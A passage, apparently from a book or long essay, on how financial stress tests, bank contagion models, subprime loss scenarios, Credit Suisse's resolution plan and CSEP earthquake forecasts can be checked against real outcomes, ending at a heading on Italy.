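Tests against simpler measures gave less favourable results. Julien Idier and colleagues tested which pre-crisis figures best predicted the share price losses of 65 large American banks during the crisis. Ordinary balance sheet figures, such as the ratio of capital to risky assets, did better than the market-based estimate of losses on which SRISK relies. Sylvain Benoit and colleagues found that different systemic-risk measures picked out different banks, and that their rankings largely matched those produced by sorting banks by market risk or total debt. SRISK and CoVaR may still be convenient because anyone can update them daily, but there is little evidence that they add much to simpler figures.

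*Contagion simulations* trace losses from bank to bank. The researcher starts with a table of what each bank has lent to each of the others, assumes that one bank fails, and subtracts the resulting losses from its lenders' capital. Any lender whose losses exceed its capital fails too, and the researcher repeats the calculation until no more banks fail.

The results depend heavily on the country and the assumptions. Craig Furfine used records of overnight loans between American banks in 1998 and found that, if loss rates were in line with past failures, one bank's failure would bring down others holding no more than 1 percent of the industry's assets. Christian Upper and Andreas Worms found that in Germany a single failure could bring down banks with up to 15 percent of the system's assets, even with the guarantees that protected savings and cooperative banks. Neither country had a comparable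 cascade on record, so neither result could be checked against a real one.

But researchers could check parts of the simulations. Many researchers did not know which banks had lent to which, so they assumed that each bank spread its lending as evenly as the totals allowed. Paolo Mistrulli had data on the actual loans between Italian banks, ran the simulation both ways, and found that assuming an even spread usually understated contagion. Rajkamal Iyer and José-Luis Peydró studied the failure of an Indian cooperative bank that collapsed after a fraud in 2001. They found that depositors withdrew more money from banks with larger exposures to it. A simulation that counts only losses on loans leaves out these withdrawals, so it may understate contagion even if its loan data are perfect.

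### Checking a stress test before its recession comes

The US Federal Reserve tests large banks every year against an imaginary recession. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 component models that project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. In the 2026 scenario, published in February, unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026). In June, the Federal Reserve reported that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion on loans in this scenario, but that all would stay above the minimum capital requirement (Federal Reserve, 2026). Nobody can compare the projected loan losses with real ones unless such a recession happens.

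Supervisors can at least check how the models work. Federal Reserve staff who did not build a model review its data, assumptions and code, and outside academics advise on the process. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025) mentions another check, a rerun of the 2025 stress test with both the existing models and proposed new ones. Comparing the results shows how much the projected losses depend on the choice of model, but not which set of projections is more accurate.

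Researchers can test crisis models more directly in milder conditions. Thomas Philippon, Pierre Pessarossi and Boubacar Camara used the losses projected under the baseline and adverse scenarios of the 2014 European stress test to work out how sensitive each bank's losses were to the economy. As a simplified example, suppose a bank projects losses of 1 percent with unemployment at 10 percent and 3 percent with unemployment at 14 percent. Each extra point of unemployment then adds half a point of losses. If unemployment turns out to be 11 percent, the bank should lose 1.5 percent, and a researcher can compare this with its actual loss.

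Using actual economic conditions in this way, they found the tests were informative and unbiased on average, but seemed to underestimate risks in countries whose banking systems were already weak. This is probably the best available evidence that such models contain real information about banks. It does not cover the sudden changes in behaviour that Alfaro and Drehmann found in crises, because Europe had no slump as severe as the adverse scenario in the years that followed.

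Sometimes part of a scenario does occur. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, American unemployment reached nearly 15 percent, well above the 10 percent peak in that year's test. Loan losses stayed far below the projections, largely because the government gave money to households and businesses, and lenders let borrowers delay repayments. House prices rose instead of falling. The pandemic showed that mass unemployment need not cause huge loan losses, but it didn't test what would happen if unemployment rose and house prices fell together without that support.

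A bank can also fail in a situation that its supervisors' main scenario leaves out. The Federal Reserve models its severe scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which interest rates typically fell. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had not yet been required to take the Federal Reserve's test, but supervisors would have learned little about this danger from seeing it pass a scenario with falling rates.

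European supervisors rely more on comparing independent estimates. In the EU-wide stress test, banks calculate their own losses under a common scenario. Mirza and Żochowski (2017), in *Macroprudential policy analysis and tools*, describe how supervisors challenged those figures in 2016 using benchmarks, their own models and their knowledge of each bank. FF News reports that the Bank of England planned to use both its own estimates and the banks' in its 2025 test.

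Such comparisons are good at exposing a bank that overstates its own resilience. They are less useful for finding errors that banks and supervisors share, since both learn from much the same history. The European Central Bank therefore also uses its models to explore risks outside the common scenario. Luis de Guindos, its vice-president at the time, wrote that this work had found "some pockets of vulnerability" in a banking system that had done well in the main test (de Guindos (2025), in *Stress testing at the ECB*).

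### Should banks see the test in advance?

Publishing a model lets outsiders look for mistakes that no crisis has yet exposed. The Federal Reserve released the equations and coefficients of its stress test models, for those that have them, and argued that comments from academics, analysts and banks should improve the models. Its board adopted the new approach by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*), which should help cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half.

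Michael Barr, formerly in charge of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, cast the vote against. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, compares full disclosure to giving students the exam questions. In the late 2010s some banks bought cheap short-term protection against a deep recession much like the one in the test. This cut their projected losses by billions of dollars, but renewing the protection in a real recession would have been ruinously expensive. Barr also expects banks to object when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them, so each round of comments makes the test a little easier. He fears that slow revisions would leave the models out of date, as happened with the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008.

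There is already some evidence of delay. The Federal Reserve kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models, and Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this left the requirements based on outdated information. Faster procedures might fix the delay, but his worry about gaming is harder to dismiss. If a bank has adjusted its assets to suit a published model, a good result is weaker evidence that it would survive a recession. But publication also allows outside scrutiny, which is one of the few checks on a model whose scenario has never happened, and academics have less reason than banks to look only for mistakes in one direction.

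### Diagnosis or prediction?

Some economists, including Calem, Canals-Cerda and colleagues in *Peacetime Stress Testing*, think stress tests are most useful for diagnosis and that critics expect the wrong thing of them. Models fitted to the last downturn may not predict losses in the next, because banks' risks change in between and borrowers may behave differently. A test can still reveal that a bank depends heavily on one kind of property loan, even if the projected loss on those loans is quite inaccurate. On this view, Alfaro and Drehmann's results are a reason not to take the figures literally, but not a reason to stop testing.

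Berkowitz argued against keeping stress tests separate from ordinary forecasts. Without a probability, managers cannot tell whether a scenario that bankrupts the bank is a serious danger or too unlikely to matter. He proposed putting the stress scenario into the bank's main risk model. With probability 1 − α the model draws market movements from their usual distribution, and with probability α it draws them from the stress distribution. The bank then has one forecast of its losses and can backtest it.

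This would make a bank state how likely it thinks the scenario is, which is an advantage. But backtesting is much less useful when the scenario is rare. If α is 1 in 2,500 trading days, or about once in ten years, the chance of a year without the scenario is 90 percent. If α is really twice that, the chance is still 82 percent. A year without the scenario therefore barely helps distinguish the two rates, let alone test the size of the losses in the stress distribution.

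A more basic difficulty with calling a stress test diagnostic is that supervisors draw predictions from it and use it to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve says that its scenarios "are not forecasts", which is true in that it does not estimate how likely the recession is. But it also says the results confirm that large banks could withstand a severe recession, which is a prediction about what would happen if one came. The projected losses also help set each bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 to 9 percent in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.5 percent, it needs an extra buffer of 3.5 percent. A bank that has to hold billions of dollars more capital because of the projected losses can reasonably ask whether they are accurate.

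Barr would resolve this by setting the buffers through ordinary regulation and using stress tests mainly to find weaknesses. Supervisors could then try many scenarios and revise them quickly, without publishing every change for comment. He accepts that a general formula would suit individual banks less well than buffers based on their own results, and he would let the Federal Reserve add requirements for particular banks in exceptional cases.

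## What happened when house prices fell

When American house prices fell after 2006, researchers could compare the losses projected in a stress scenario with real ones. In August 2005 two analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu, had estimated losses on a pool of *subprime* mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit histories. Banks bought thousands of these loans at a time and sold investors the right to the repayments. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) reproduce the analysts' five scenarios in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*

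| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Unnamed | +8% | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives the expected loss:

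0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 ≈ 6.0 percent

In the meltdown scenario, house prices fall by about 14 percent over three years. Prices actually fell slightly more than that in the three years after the report, according to Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*. By early 2012, analysts expected securities made up largely of loans from the second half of 2005 to lose about 22 percent. The figure was still partly a forecast because some of the loans were outstanding.

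A loss of 22 percent is nearly four times the expected loss of 6 percent, but only about 1.3 times the loss in the meltdown scenario. Part of the gap from the meltdown scenario is because prices fell further than it assumed. The analysts therefore predicted the consequences of a fall in prices well, but estimated its probability badly. If they had swapped the probabilities of the base and meltdown scenarios, their expected loss would have been 11.2 percent.

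One meltdown is evidence against a probability of 5 percent but does not refute it. If a reader in 2005 thought the right figure was equally likely to be 5 percent or 25 percent, the meltdown should have lowered their credence in the 5 percent figure from 50 to about 17 percent. The list of scenarios had another weakness, which was visible in advance. The five probabilities add up to 100 percent, so on a literal reading the analysts gave no chance to anything worse than their meltdown scenario.

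The analysts were also roughly right about which investors would lose money. Banks divided each pool of mortgages into *tranches*, and losses fell on the lowest-rated tranche first. The analysts expected a meltdown to cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA-rated mortgage securities that banks created in 2006.

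But banks had also bundled lower-rated tranches from many pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, and obtained AAA ratings for the safest parts. Investors lost money on about 90 percent of the AAA-rated parts issued in 2006. Bundling protects investors when borrowers default for separate reasons, such as illness or job loss. It helps much less when house prices fall nationwide and the lower tranches of most pools fail together. The Lehman estimates had already implied that this would happen in a meltdown.

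### Why did a national fall seem so unlikely?

The analysts' probabilities implied that house prices would rise by about 5 percent a year on average over the next three years. Prices had risen by less than 1 percent a year after inflation from 1890 to 2004. In December 2005, analysts at another bank called the risk of a national fall "remote", because prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972.

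By the 3/n rule, 33 years without a fall give an upper limit of about 9 percent on the yearly risk of one. At that rate, the chance of at least one falling year in the next three would be about 25 percent. House prices move in long swings, so 33 consecutive years contain much less information than 33 independent trials, and the real limit should be higher. The record therefore did not justify calling a fall remote. Analysts at a third bank pointed out that the record showed no falls only because prices were not adjusted for inflation. Adjusted prices had fallen many times.

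The banks closest to the mortgage business kept much of the risk themselves. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its funds that failed after investing heavily in subprime securities. Lehman sold mortgage securities, so its two analysts may have meant the 5 percent as a sales pitch. The losses elsewhere don't prove what the analysts believed, but they fit sincere optimism better than deceit.

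The blog post *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* asks how experts could correctly answer the hard question of what their investments would lose at given house prices, yet fail on the easy question of whether prices would keep rising. The reason may be that they had far more data on the supposedly hard question. Analysts could compare many thousands of borrowers in different towns, but they had only one national history of house prices, with no large fall in recent decades.

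Better use of that history would have helped. The finance scholar Gunter Löffler ran standard time-series models of the kind available in 2005 and found that they produced price scenarios worse than the actual fall. Such models estimate how price growth in one period depends on growth in earlier periods, and house prices have strong momentum. Suppose 80 percent of any unexpected fall in growth carries over from each quarter to the next. A surprise of 1 percent then eventually lowers prices by

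1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 percent

A few bad shocks in a row can produce a larger fall than any in the data. Alfaro and Drehmann's scenarios used only one bad shock, and they were milder than every crisis of 2007 and 2008.

Löffler's finding undermines the excuse that the fall was worse than anything a reasonable analyst could have put into a stress test. It does not mean that the models predicted a crash. An extreme scenario comes from the bad end of a model's range, which can include a severe fall even if the model gives it a low probability.

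Some investors reached a gloomier view with simpler methods. The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, saw that house prices had risen by 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by over 7 percent a year in the next five years. He bet on a fall and made $15 billion. His bet shows that the warning signs were public, but a single win is weak evidence of skill, since people who made similar bets too early and lost are easier to forget.

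### Extrapolating from a boom

The analysts might simply have been lucky with their loss estimates. Gerardi and colleagues therefore tested whether someone in 2005 could have worked out how sensitive foreclosures were to house prices. They wrote the growth in foreclosures as

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The first factor on the right is the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices, and the second is the change in prices. The researchers fitted their models using only data up to the end of 2004, then supplied the actual path of prices. This removed any error about prices, so any remaining error had to come from elsewhere, above all from the estimated sensitivity.

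They had property records for Massachusetts going back to 1990, which followed each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. They fitted one model to the whole period and another to only the boom years, when prices in the state rose by more than 10 percent a year. They compared each model's forecasts with actual foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought homes with subprime loans.

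| Data used to fit the model | Included a fall in prices? | Share of foreclosures forecast, 2004 buyers | Share of foreclosures forecast, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004 | Yes | Just over half | About a third |
| 2000–2004 | No | Almost 85% | 63% |

The boom-years model worked as well as it did because owners' equity varied even while prices were rising. In the model, equity was the home's value minus the original loan, expressed as a percentage of that loan. Someone who borrows 90 percent of the purchase price starts with equity of 11 percent. If prices rise by 10 percent, equity doubles to 22 percent. If they fall by 15 percent, it drops to about −6 percent. Few owners had negative equity between 2000 and 2004, but some had much less equity than others and lost their homes more often, so the researchers could estimate how the risk of losing a home changed with equity and extend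 the curve below zero.

The result then depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.25 percent of owners with 20 percent equity lose their homes each year, and 0.5 percent of those with 10 percent equity. A straight line through these two points gives a risk of 1.25 percent for owners with −20 percent equity. A curve through the same points, on which the risk doubles with every 10-point drop in equity, gives 4 percent.

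Gerardi and colleagues used a model that curves upwards in this way, and they acknowledge that a linear model could not have done the same. There was also a good economic reason to expect the risk to rise steeply. An owner who can't keep up the payments can sell the home and repay the loan if they have plenty of equity, but with negative equity the sale would not raise enough. So the extrapolation relied on both the data and an understanding of why people default.

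The model with data from an earlier fall did worse. Massachusetts house prices had dropped by more than 20 percent between 1988 and 1992, but few people then bought homes with subprime loans. The estimated foreclosure risk of subprime buyers was 3.4 times that of other buyers using the longer record, and about 5.5 times using the boom-years record. A past occurrence of the trigger is less useful if the people exposed to it have changed.

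The extrapolation was less accurate with the national data that the industry normally used, which followed loans instead of owners. Given the actual path of prices, a model based on this data forecast that 9.3 percent of loans from 2005 would default within 36 months, up 18 percent from 7.9 percent for loans from 2004. The real increase was far larger. Refinancing caused much of the error. If someone refinanced twice and then lost the home, the loan data recorded two successes and one failure, while the property records showed only the failure. As long as prices rose, troubled borrowers could refinance easily, which made subprime lending look safer than it was.

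Researchers who already knew about the crisis ran these backtests. They admit that the forecasts depended on how they set up the model, so an optimist in 2005 could have chosen a version that predicted few defaults. They also could not tell whether their models fell short because the curve was wrong or because lenders had lowered their standards in ways the data did not record.

Analysts at the bank JPMorgan provided a cleaner test because they published their estimates in April 2006, before most of the damage. They compared cities where prices had risen by different amounts since borrowers took out their loans. In Greeley, Colorado, prices had risen by 6 percent and 20 percent of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, the figures were 88 percent and 2 percent. Gerardi and colleagues later extended JPMorgan's estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices and got a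 delinquency rate of 35 percent and losses of 4 percent by May 2008. The actual figures for a comparable set of loans were 39 percent and 4.3 percent. Cities with weak price growth were therefore a decent guide to the effects of a national fall.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's, which graded mortgage securities for investors, did much worse. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which prices fell by 30 percent over two years for half the loans and by 10 percent for the rest. The scenario was close to what happened, but the agency expected total losses of only 5.8 percent and no damage to any security with an investment-grade rating. Another bank's analysts ran the same scenario and got losses more than twice as high.

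For the first three years, though, the agency's projected losses of about 3.4 percent were close to the actual ones. It underestimated the larger losses that came later, so a check against early results would have made a bad model look good. The agency was optimistic about subprime securities because it thought a fall in prices would do little harm, while most banks were optimistic because they thought a large fall would not happen.

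### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress test. Some prominent economists judged that the risk of insolvency would be "effectively zero" if the companies met the standard.

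Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. But Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) note in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that corrected accounts later showed Fannie Mae had almost exactly the required amount in 2003. In September 2008 the government declared both companies insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

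Frame and colleagues examined the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business, and found two main problems. The regulator had estimated its default model on loans from 1979 to 1997 and never re-estimated it while the rule was in force. It also never added variables such as borrowers' credit scores or whether lenders had checked their incomes, although lending practices had changed considerably. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model had forecast.

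The price scenario was also too mild. The law required the regulator to base it on the worst regional mortgage losses on record, and the regulator chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the scenario fell by 11 percent from peak to trough, compared with 18 percent in the actual crisis by the researchers' measure. Scenario prices also rose for the first ten quarters, so borrowers had two and a half years to build up equity before the decline, during a period when the risk of default on new loans normally increases.

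To see how much each problem mattered, the researchers reran the test with changes.

| Version of the test | When it would have shown too little capital |
|---|---|
| Original model and price scenario | Not before July 2008 |
| Model re-estimated every quarter, with more information about borrowers | About mid-2007 |
| The same improved model, with the actual fall in prices | End of 2006 |

It is fairer to criticize the regulator for not making the first improvement, because it could have obtained the necessary information at the time. The last row relies on hindsight about prices. Frame and colleagues do not treat the mild scenario as proof of a bad test, since capital rules strict enough for every imaginable fall could cost more than they are worth. But the regulator needed no hindsight to consider a scenario in which prices fell without a long initial rise. Lehman's analysts had published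 such a scenario in 2005, even if they thought it unlikely.

A warning in mid-2007 might not have saved the companies. The loans that did most to sink them dated from 2007 and 2008, and the test counted only mortgages already on their books. Including future loans would have required guessing how many the companies would buy and how risky those loans would be. The regulator also had a practical reason to leave the model alone, since the law required it to publish the model in full, which made any important change slow and cumbersome.

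### A plan that nobody used at Credit Suisse

Lehman's analysts underestimated the probability that house prices would fall, while Standard & Poor's and the housing regulator had poor models of what would happen if they did. The fall in prices exposed both kinds of mistake. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the authorities had a plan for the failure of a large bank but did not use it, so the collapse did not test the theory behind the plan.

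After the 2008 crisis, governments wanted large banks to be able to fail without a panic or a bailout. Under the Swiss plan, the financial regulator would take over Credit Suisse over a weekend and wipe out its shareholders. It would then carry out a *bail-in*, turning tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into shares. The bank would open on Monday with fresh capital and new owners, and its payments and other essential services would continue. The theory was that if the authorities did this when a global bank failed, its investors would bear the losses and the trouble would not spread.

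Credit Suisse had suffered years of scandals and losses, and customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. Withdrawals surged again after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States on 10 March 2023. An emergency credit line from the Swiss central bank did not stop the withdrawals. On Sunday 19 March the Swiss government announced that UBS would buy its rival Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs.

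The government used emergency powers to let the sale of Credit Suisse go ahead without a shareholder vote. It guaranteed 100 billion francs of central bank loans and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets. The regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, but holders of the much larger stock of bonds intended for a bail-in lost nothing. Shareholders, whom the plan would have wiped out, received UBS shares. UBS gave up the government guarantees that August, and taxpayers paid for no losses under them.

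Swiss finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter defended the sale by arguing that the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, reviewed the case later that year and still considered the general approach sound and feasible. It also identified obstacles, including the difficulty of carrying out a bail-in under the securities laws of several countries. Neither she nor the Board could point to a global bank that had gone through the procedure.

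Two easily confused theories applied to Credit Suisse. The first was that if a global bank failed, the authorities would follow their plan. Credit Suisse failed and they did something else, which counts against that theory. The second was that if the authorities followed the plan, the failure would be orderly. That theory remains untested because they didn't follow it, just as the withdrawal from Kherson left the estimate about an encirclement untested.

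The sale is still weak evidence against the second theory, because officials who had studied the plan closely were unwilling to rely on it. But they may have rejected it mainly because a buyer was available, or because they didn't want to try a new procedure on such a large bank hours before markets opened. The way Credit Suisse collapsed is a better reason to doubt the theory. The bank still met its capital requirements on paper when customers rushed to withdraw their money. A bail-in would have given it more capital without directly providing cash, and nobody knows whether the extra capital would have calmed customers.

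Smaller failures provide some evidence. In 2017 European authorities wiped out the shareholders and junior bondholders of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sold it to its larger rival Santander for one euro. Banco Popular opened as usual the next morning. This showed that authorities could impose losses on investors overnight without causing a panic, but here too the authorities had a buyer, so the case did not test whether a bank can survive a bail-in on its own.

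Analysts can correct a probability by studying a longer history of prices, and a regulator can re-estimate a default model as new loans go bad, but a plan that nobody has tried has produced no errors to correct. Authorities can rehearse parts of it, such as valuing the bank's assets over a weekend or keeping its access to payment systems, but they cannot rehearse the reaction of depositors who believe their money is at risk. As long as the bank can be sold, a government will be tempted to arrange a sale and leave the plan untested. Switzerland may not have that option next time, because UBS has no domestic rival large enough to buy it.

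## Prospective tests on many smaller earthquakes

Seismologists who forecast smaller earthquakes have plenty of errors to learn from, because California and its surroundings have an earthquake of about magnitude 4 or more roughly once a week. Since 2007 they have tested forecasts against such earthquakes in a shared programme, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP). It has hosted more than 440 models, with testing centres in California, Japan, Italy, New Zealand and China, according to Bayona, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *How Good are Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts?*

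### Why seismologists agreed on rules first

Seismologists used to argue about one prediction at a time. A prediction might name a place, a rough size and a period, and they would then disagree about whether an earthquake slightly late or outside the zone counted as a success. Even a clear success could be luck. Anyone who predicts a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in California within the next month will very probably be right. The Parkfield forecast was unusually precise, but seismologists had to wait 19 years for a single earthquake to judge it by.

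Researchers proposed many methods that worked well on past earthquakes. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer recall in *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya* that model after model then did badly on new ones. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues explain in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (2018) that people who build a model after the earthquakes have happened may unintentionally fit it to them, even if they set some of the data aside for testing. Peer review was not enough to settle the resulting disputes.

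In the early 2000s, seismologists in California therefore set up a competition called the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment, or RELM. Each team had to submit its forecast before 1 January 2006, and the organisers compared the forecasts with the earthquakes of the next five years. CSEP extended this approach to other regions.

Before a CSEP experiment starts, the participants agree on the region, the sizes of earthquake that count, the source of the data and the scoring methods. Each team must submit a complete forecast in a common format and cannot adjust it later. If the forecast changes from day to day, the team hands over its program and the testing centre runs it automatically. Neither the team nor the testers may reinterpret the data afterwards, so nobody can argue that a near miss should have counted.

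### Scoring a forecast

The organisers first divide the region into a grid, earthquakes into narrow bands of magnitude, and time into periods such as a single day. In California each grid cell measures 0.1 degrees of latitude by 0.1 degrees of longitude, or roughly 11 by 9 kilometres. For each combination of cell, magnitude band and period, a model gives the expected number of earthquakes, which is usually far less than one. Adding up these numbers gives the expected total for the whole region.

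The *number test* compares that total with the number of earthquakes that occurred. Suppose a model forecasts 10 earthquakes and there are 18. If earthquakes occur independently of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k earthquakes is

P(k) = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!

Adding up P(k) for 18 and above gives about 0.014. Testers usually reject a forecast if the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, is below 0.025, so they would reject this one. The forecast would have passed with any count from 4 to 17. Like the value-at-risk backtest, this test checks only the number of events, so a forecast can pass even if it gets the location of every earthquake wrong.

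A large earthquake can set off dozens of others, so earthquakes are not independent and their counts vary much more than a Poisson distribution allows. Testers often repeat the test with a negative binomial distribution, which can have the same average but a wider spread. If the variance in the example is 30 instead of 10, the probability of 18 or more earthquakes is almost 10 percent, and the forecast passes.

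A forecast with a wide spread is harder to reject, so passing a test is good evidence for a model only if its forecast was narrow enough to fail. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer warn that a highly variable model that fits poorly will often do better on such tests than one that fits well. Bray and Schoenberg, in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, also found the tests weak and potentially misleading for comparing models.

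The *space test* leaves the total aside and compares where the earthquakes occurred with where the model put them. Suppose a model expects 80 percent of earthquakes in one cell and 20 percent in another, but four of the next five are in the second cell. The probability of a result at least this bad for the model is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.007

so the forecast fails. A real grid has thousands of cells, so testers simulate many sets of earthquakes from the model and count how often the simulated locations fit the forecast as badly as the real ones do. The *magnitude test* does the same for the sizes of the earthquakes.

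### Which of two models is better?

If two models both pass these tests, or both fail, testers can still compare them by *information gain per earthquake*. For Model A compared with Model B, this is

I = (1/N) × Σ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ) − (A − B) / N

where N is the number of earthquakes, aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers that the two models expected in the cell where earthquake i occurred, and A and B are their expected totals for the whole region.

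Suppose both models forecast 10 earthquakes, 10 occur, and Model A's forecast was twice Model B's in every cell where an earthquake occurred. Model A's gain over Model B is then ln 2, or about 0.69 per earthquake. If Model A had simply doubled all of Model B's numbers, it would have forecast 20 earthquakes, and its gain would have been 0.69 − 1, or −0.31. Testers also check whether the average gain is larger than chance variation between earthquakes could explain.

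A burst of 20 earthquakes in one cell counts 20 times in this average. Bayona (2023) avoids this by measuring the gain per cell with at least one earthquake.

### Forecasts that every earthquake triggers

The most widely used forecasting models assume that each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of later ones nearby. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) describes the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, as the reference model in operational forecasting. A simplified version that ignores location is

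λ(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(mᵢ − 4) / (t − tᵢ + c)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more per day at time t, and μ is the background rate. The sum covers all earlier earthquakes, with magnitudes mᵢ and times tᵢ. Researchers estimate the constants K and c from data.

If K is 0.01 and c is very small, a magnitude 7 earthquake raises the rate by about 10 earthquakes a day after one day, by 1 after ten days and by 0.1 after a hundred days. A magnitude 4 earthquake adds only a thousandth as much. But there are roughly a thousand magnitude 4 earthquakes for every magnitude 7, so together they may set off about as many aftershocks as the magnitude 7 does. Any aftershock can also have its own aftershocks, which is why the model is called "epidemic".

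ETAS is a conditional theory because it forecasts how many earthquakes will follow if one of a given size occurs. Its trigger occurs every day, so if the model forecasts too many aftershocks, the error shows up in its scores within months.

Schorlemmer and colleagues report that several versions of ETAS reliably forecast the earthquakes that followed Japan's magnitude 9 earthquake in 2011. During major aftershock sequences, ETAS gave probabilities 100 to 1,000 times as high as those from models whose rates never change. The resulting probability may still be low, since a thousandfold increase raises a daily earthquake chance of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 100.

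Other models use physics to calculate how an earthquake changes the stress on nearby faults. The first versions did much worse than ETAS on the aftershocks of the 1992 Landers earthquake in California. Later versions did much better on a series of earthquakes near Canterbury, New Zealand, from 2010 to 2012. Both comparisons used past earthquakes, so the improvement may not carry over fully to new ones.

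### What the Californian forecasts got right

In the RELM experiment, the locations of past earthquakes, including many as small as magnitude 2, were often a better guide to moderate and strong earthquakes over the next five to ten years than fault maps or measurements of ground deformation. The best model, named HKJ after the seismologists Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, relied on these locations. According to Bayona, it was still the most informative after 15 years among the Californian models whose forecast earthquake rates do not change over time.

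Researchers then tried to improve HKJ by combining it with other models, and some of the combinations clearly beat it on past earthquakes. *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* tested 16 of these combinations on the 40 earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.95 from 2011 to 2020, and none was significantly more informative than HKJ alone. A small improvement could be hard to detect with only 40 earthquakes, many of them clustered, but the result shows why seismologists distrust success on past data.

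In the largest test in California, CSEP ran next-day forecasting models from August 2007 to August 2018. The models came from nine research groups in Italy, California, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Japan. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) published more than 50,000 of these forecasts in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, so anyone can now rescore them. They count 25 models, while the evaluation that followed in 2026 counts 27.

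That evaluation, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, compared the forecasts with 597 earthquakes of at least magnitude 3.95.

| Test | Share of the 27 models consistent with the earthquakes |
|---|---|
| Number | About a quarter |
| Space | About two thirds |
| Magnitude | 95% |

The number test was strict because there were so many earthquakes. With 597 earthquakes, a Poisson test rejects a forecast total that is wrong by more than about 8 percent. An error of that size would hardly matter to an emergency planner. Bayona, Werner and colleagues had earlier described most models' totals as nearly consistent with the observations.

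The magnitude test was probably too easy. Most versions of ETAS assume the same distribution of sizes, in which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, and draw each earthquake's size independently of earlier ones. If that distribution is roughly right for the region, almost every model will pass, and the test will be little help in choosing between them.

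Newer models and models that used smaller earthquakes as input did best in the comparisons, but the evidence that smaller earthquakes help is not clear-cut. In the supplementary material to the evaluation, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues compared versions of the same models that used earthquakes down to magnitude 2 with versions that stopped at magnitude 3. They describe the gains as statistically insignificant because the p-values are below 0.05, which would normally mean the gains are significant.

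The earthquakes also clustered. Between January 2009 and September 2010, a period that included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake just south of the Mexican border, 214 earthquakes occurred in 89 cells. A model that forecast the sequence around that magnitude 7.2 earthquake well could look much better than its rivals over the whole period.

### Ten years in Italy

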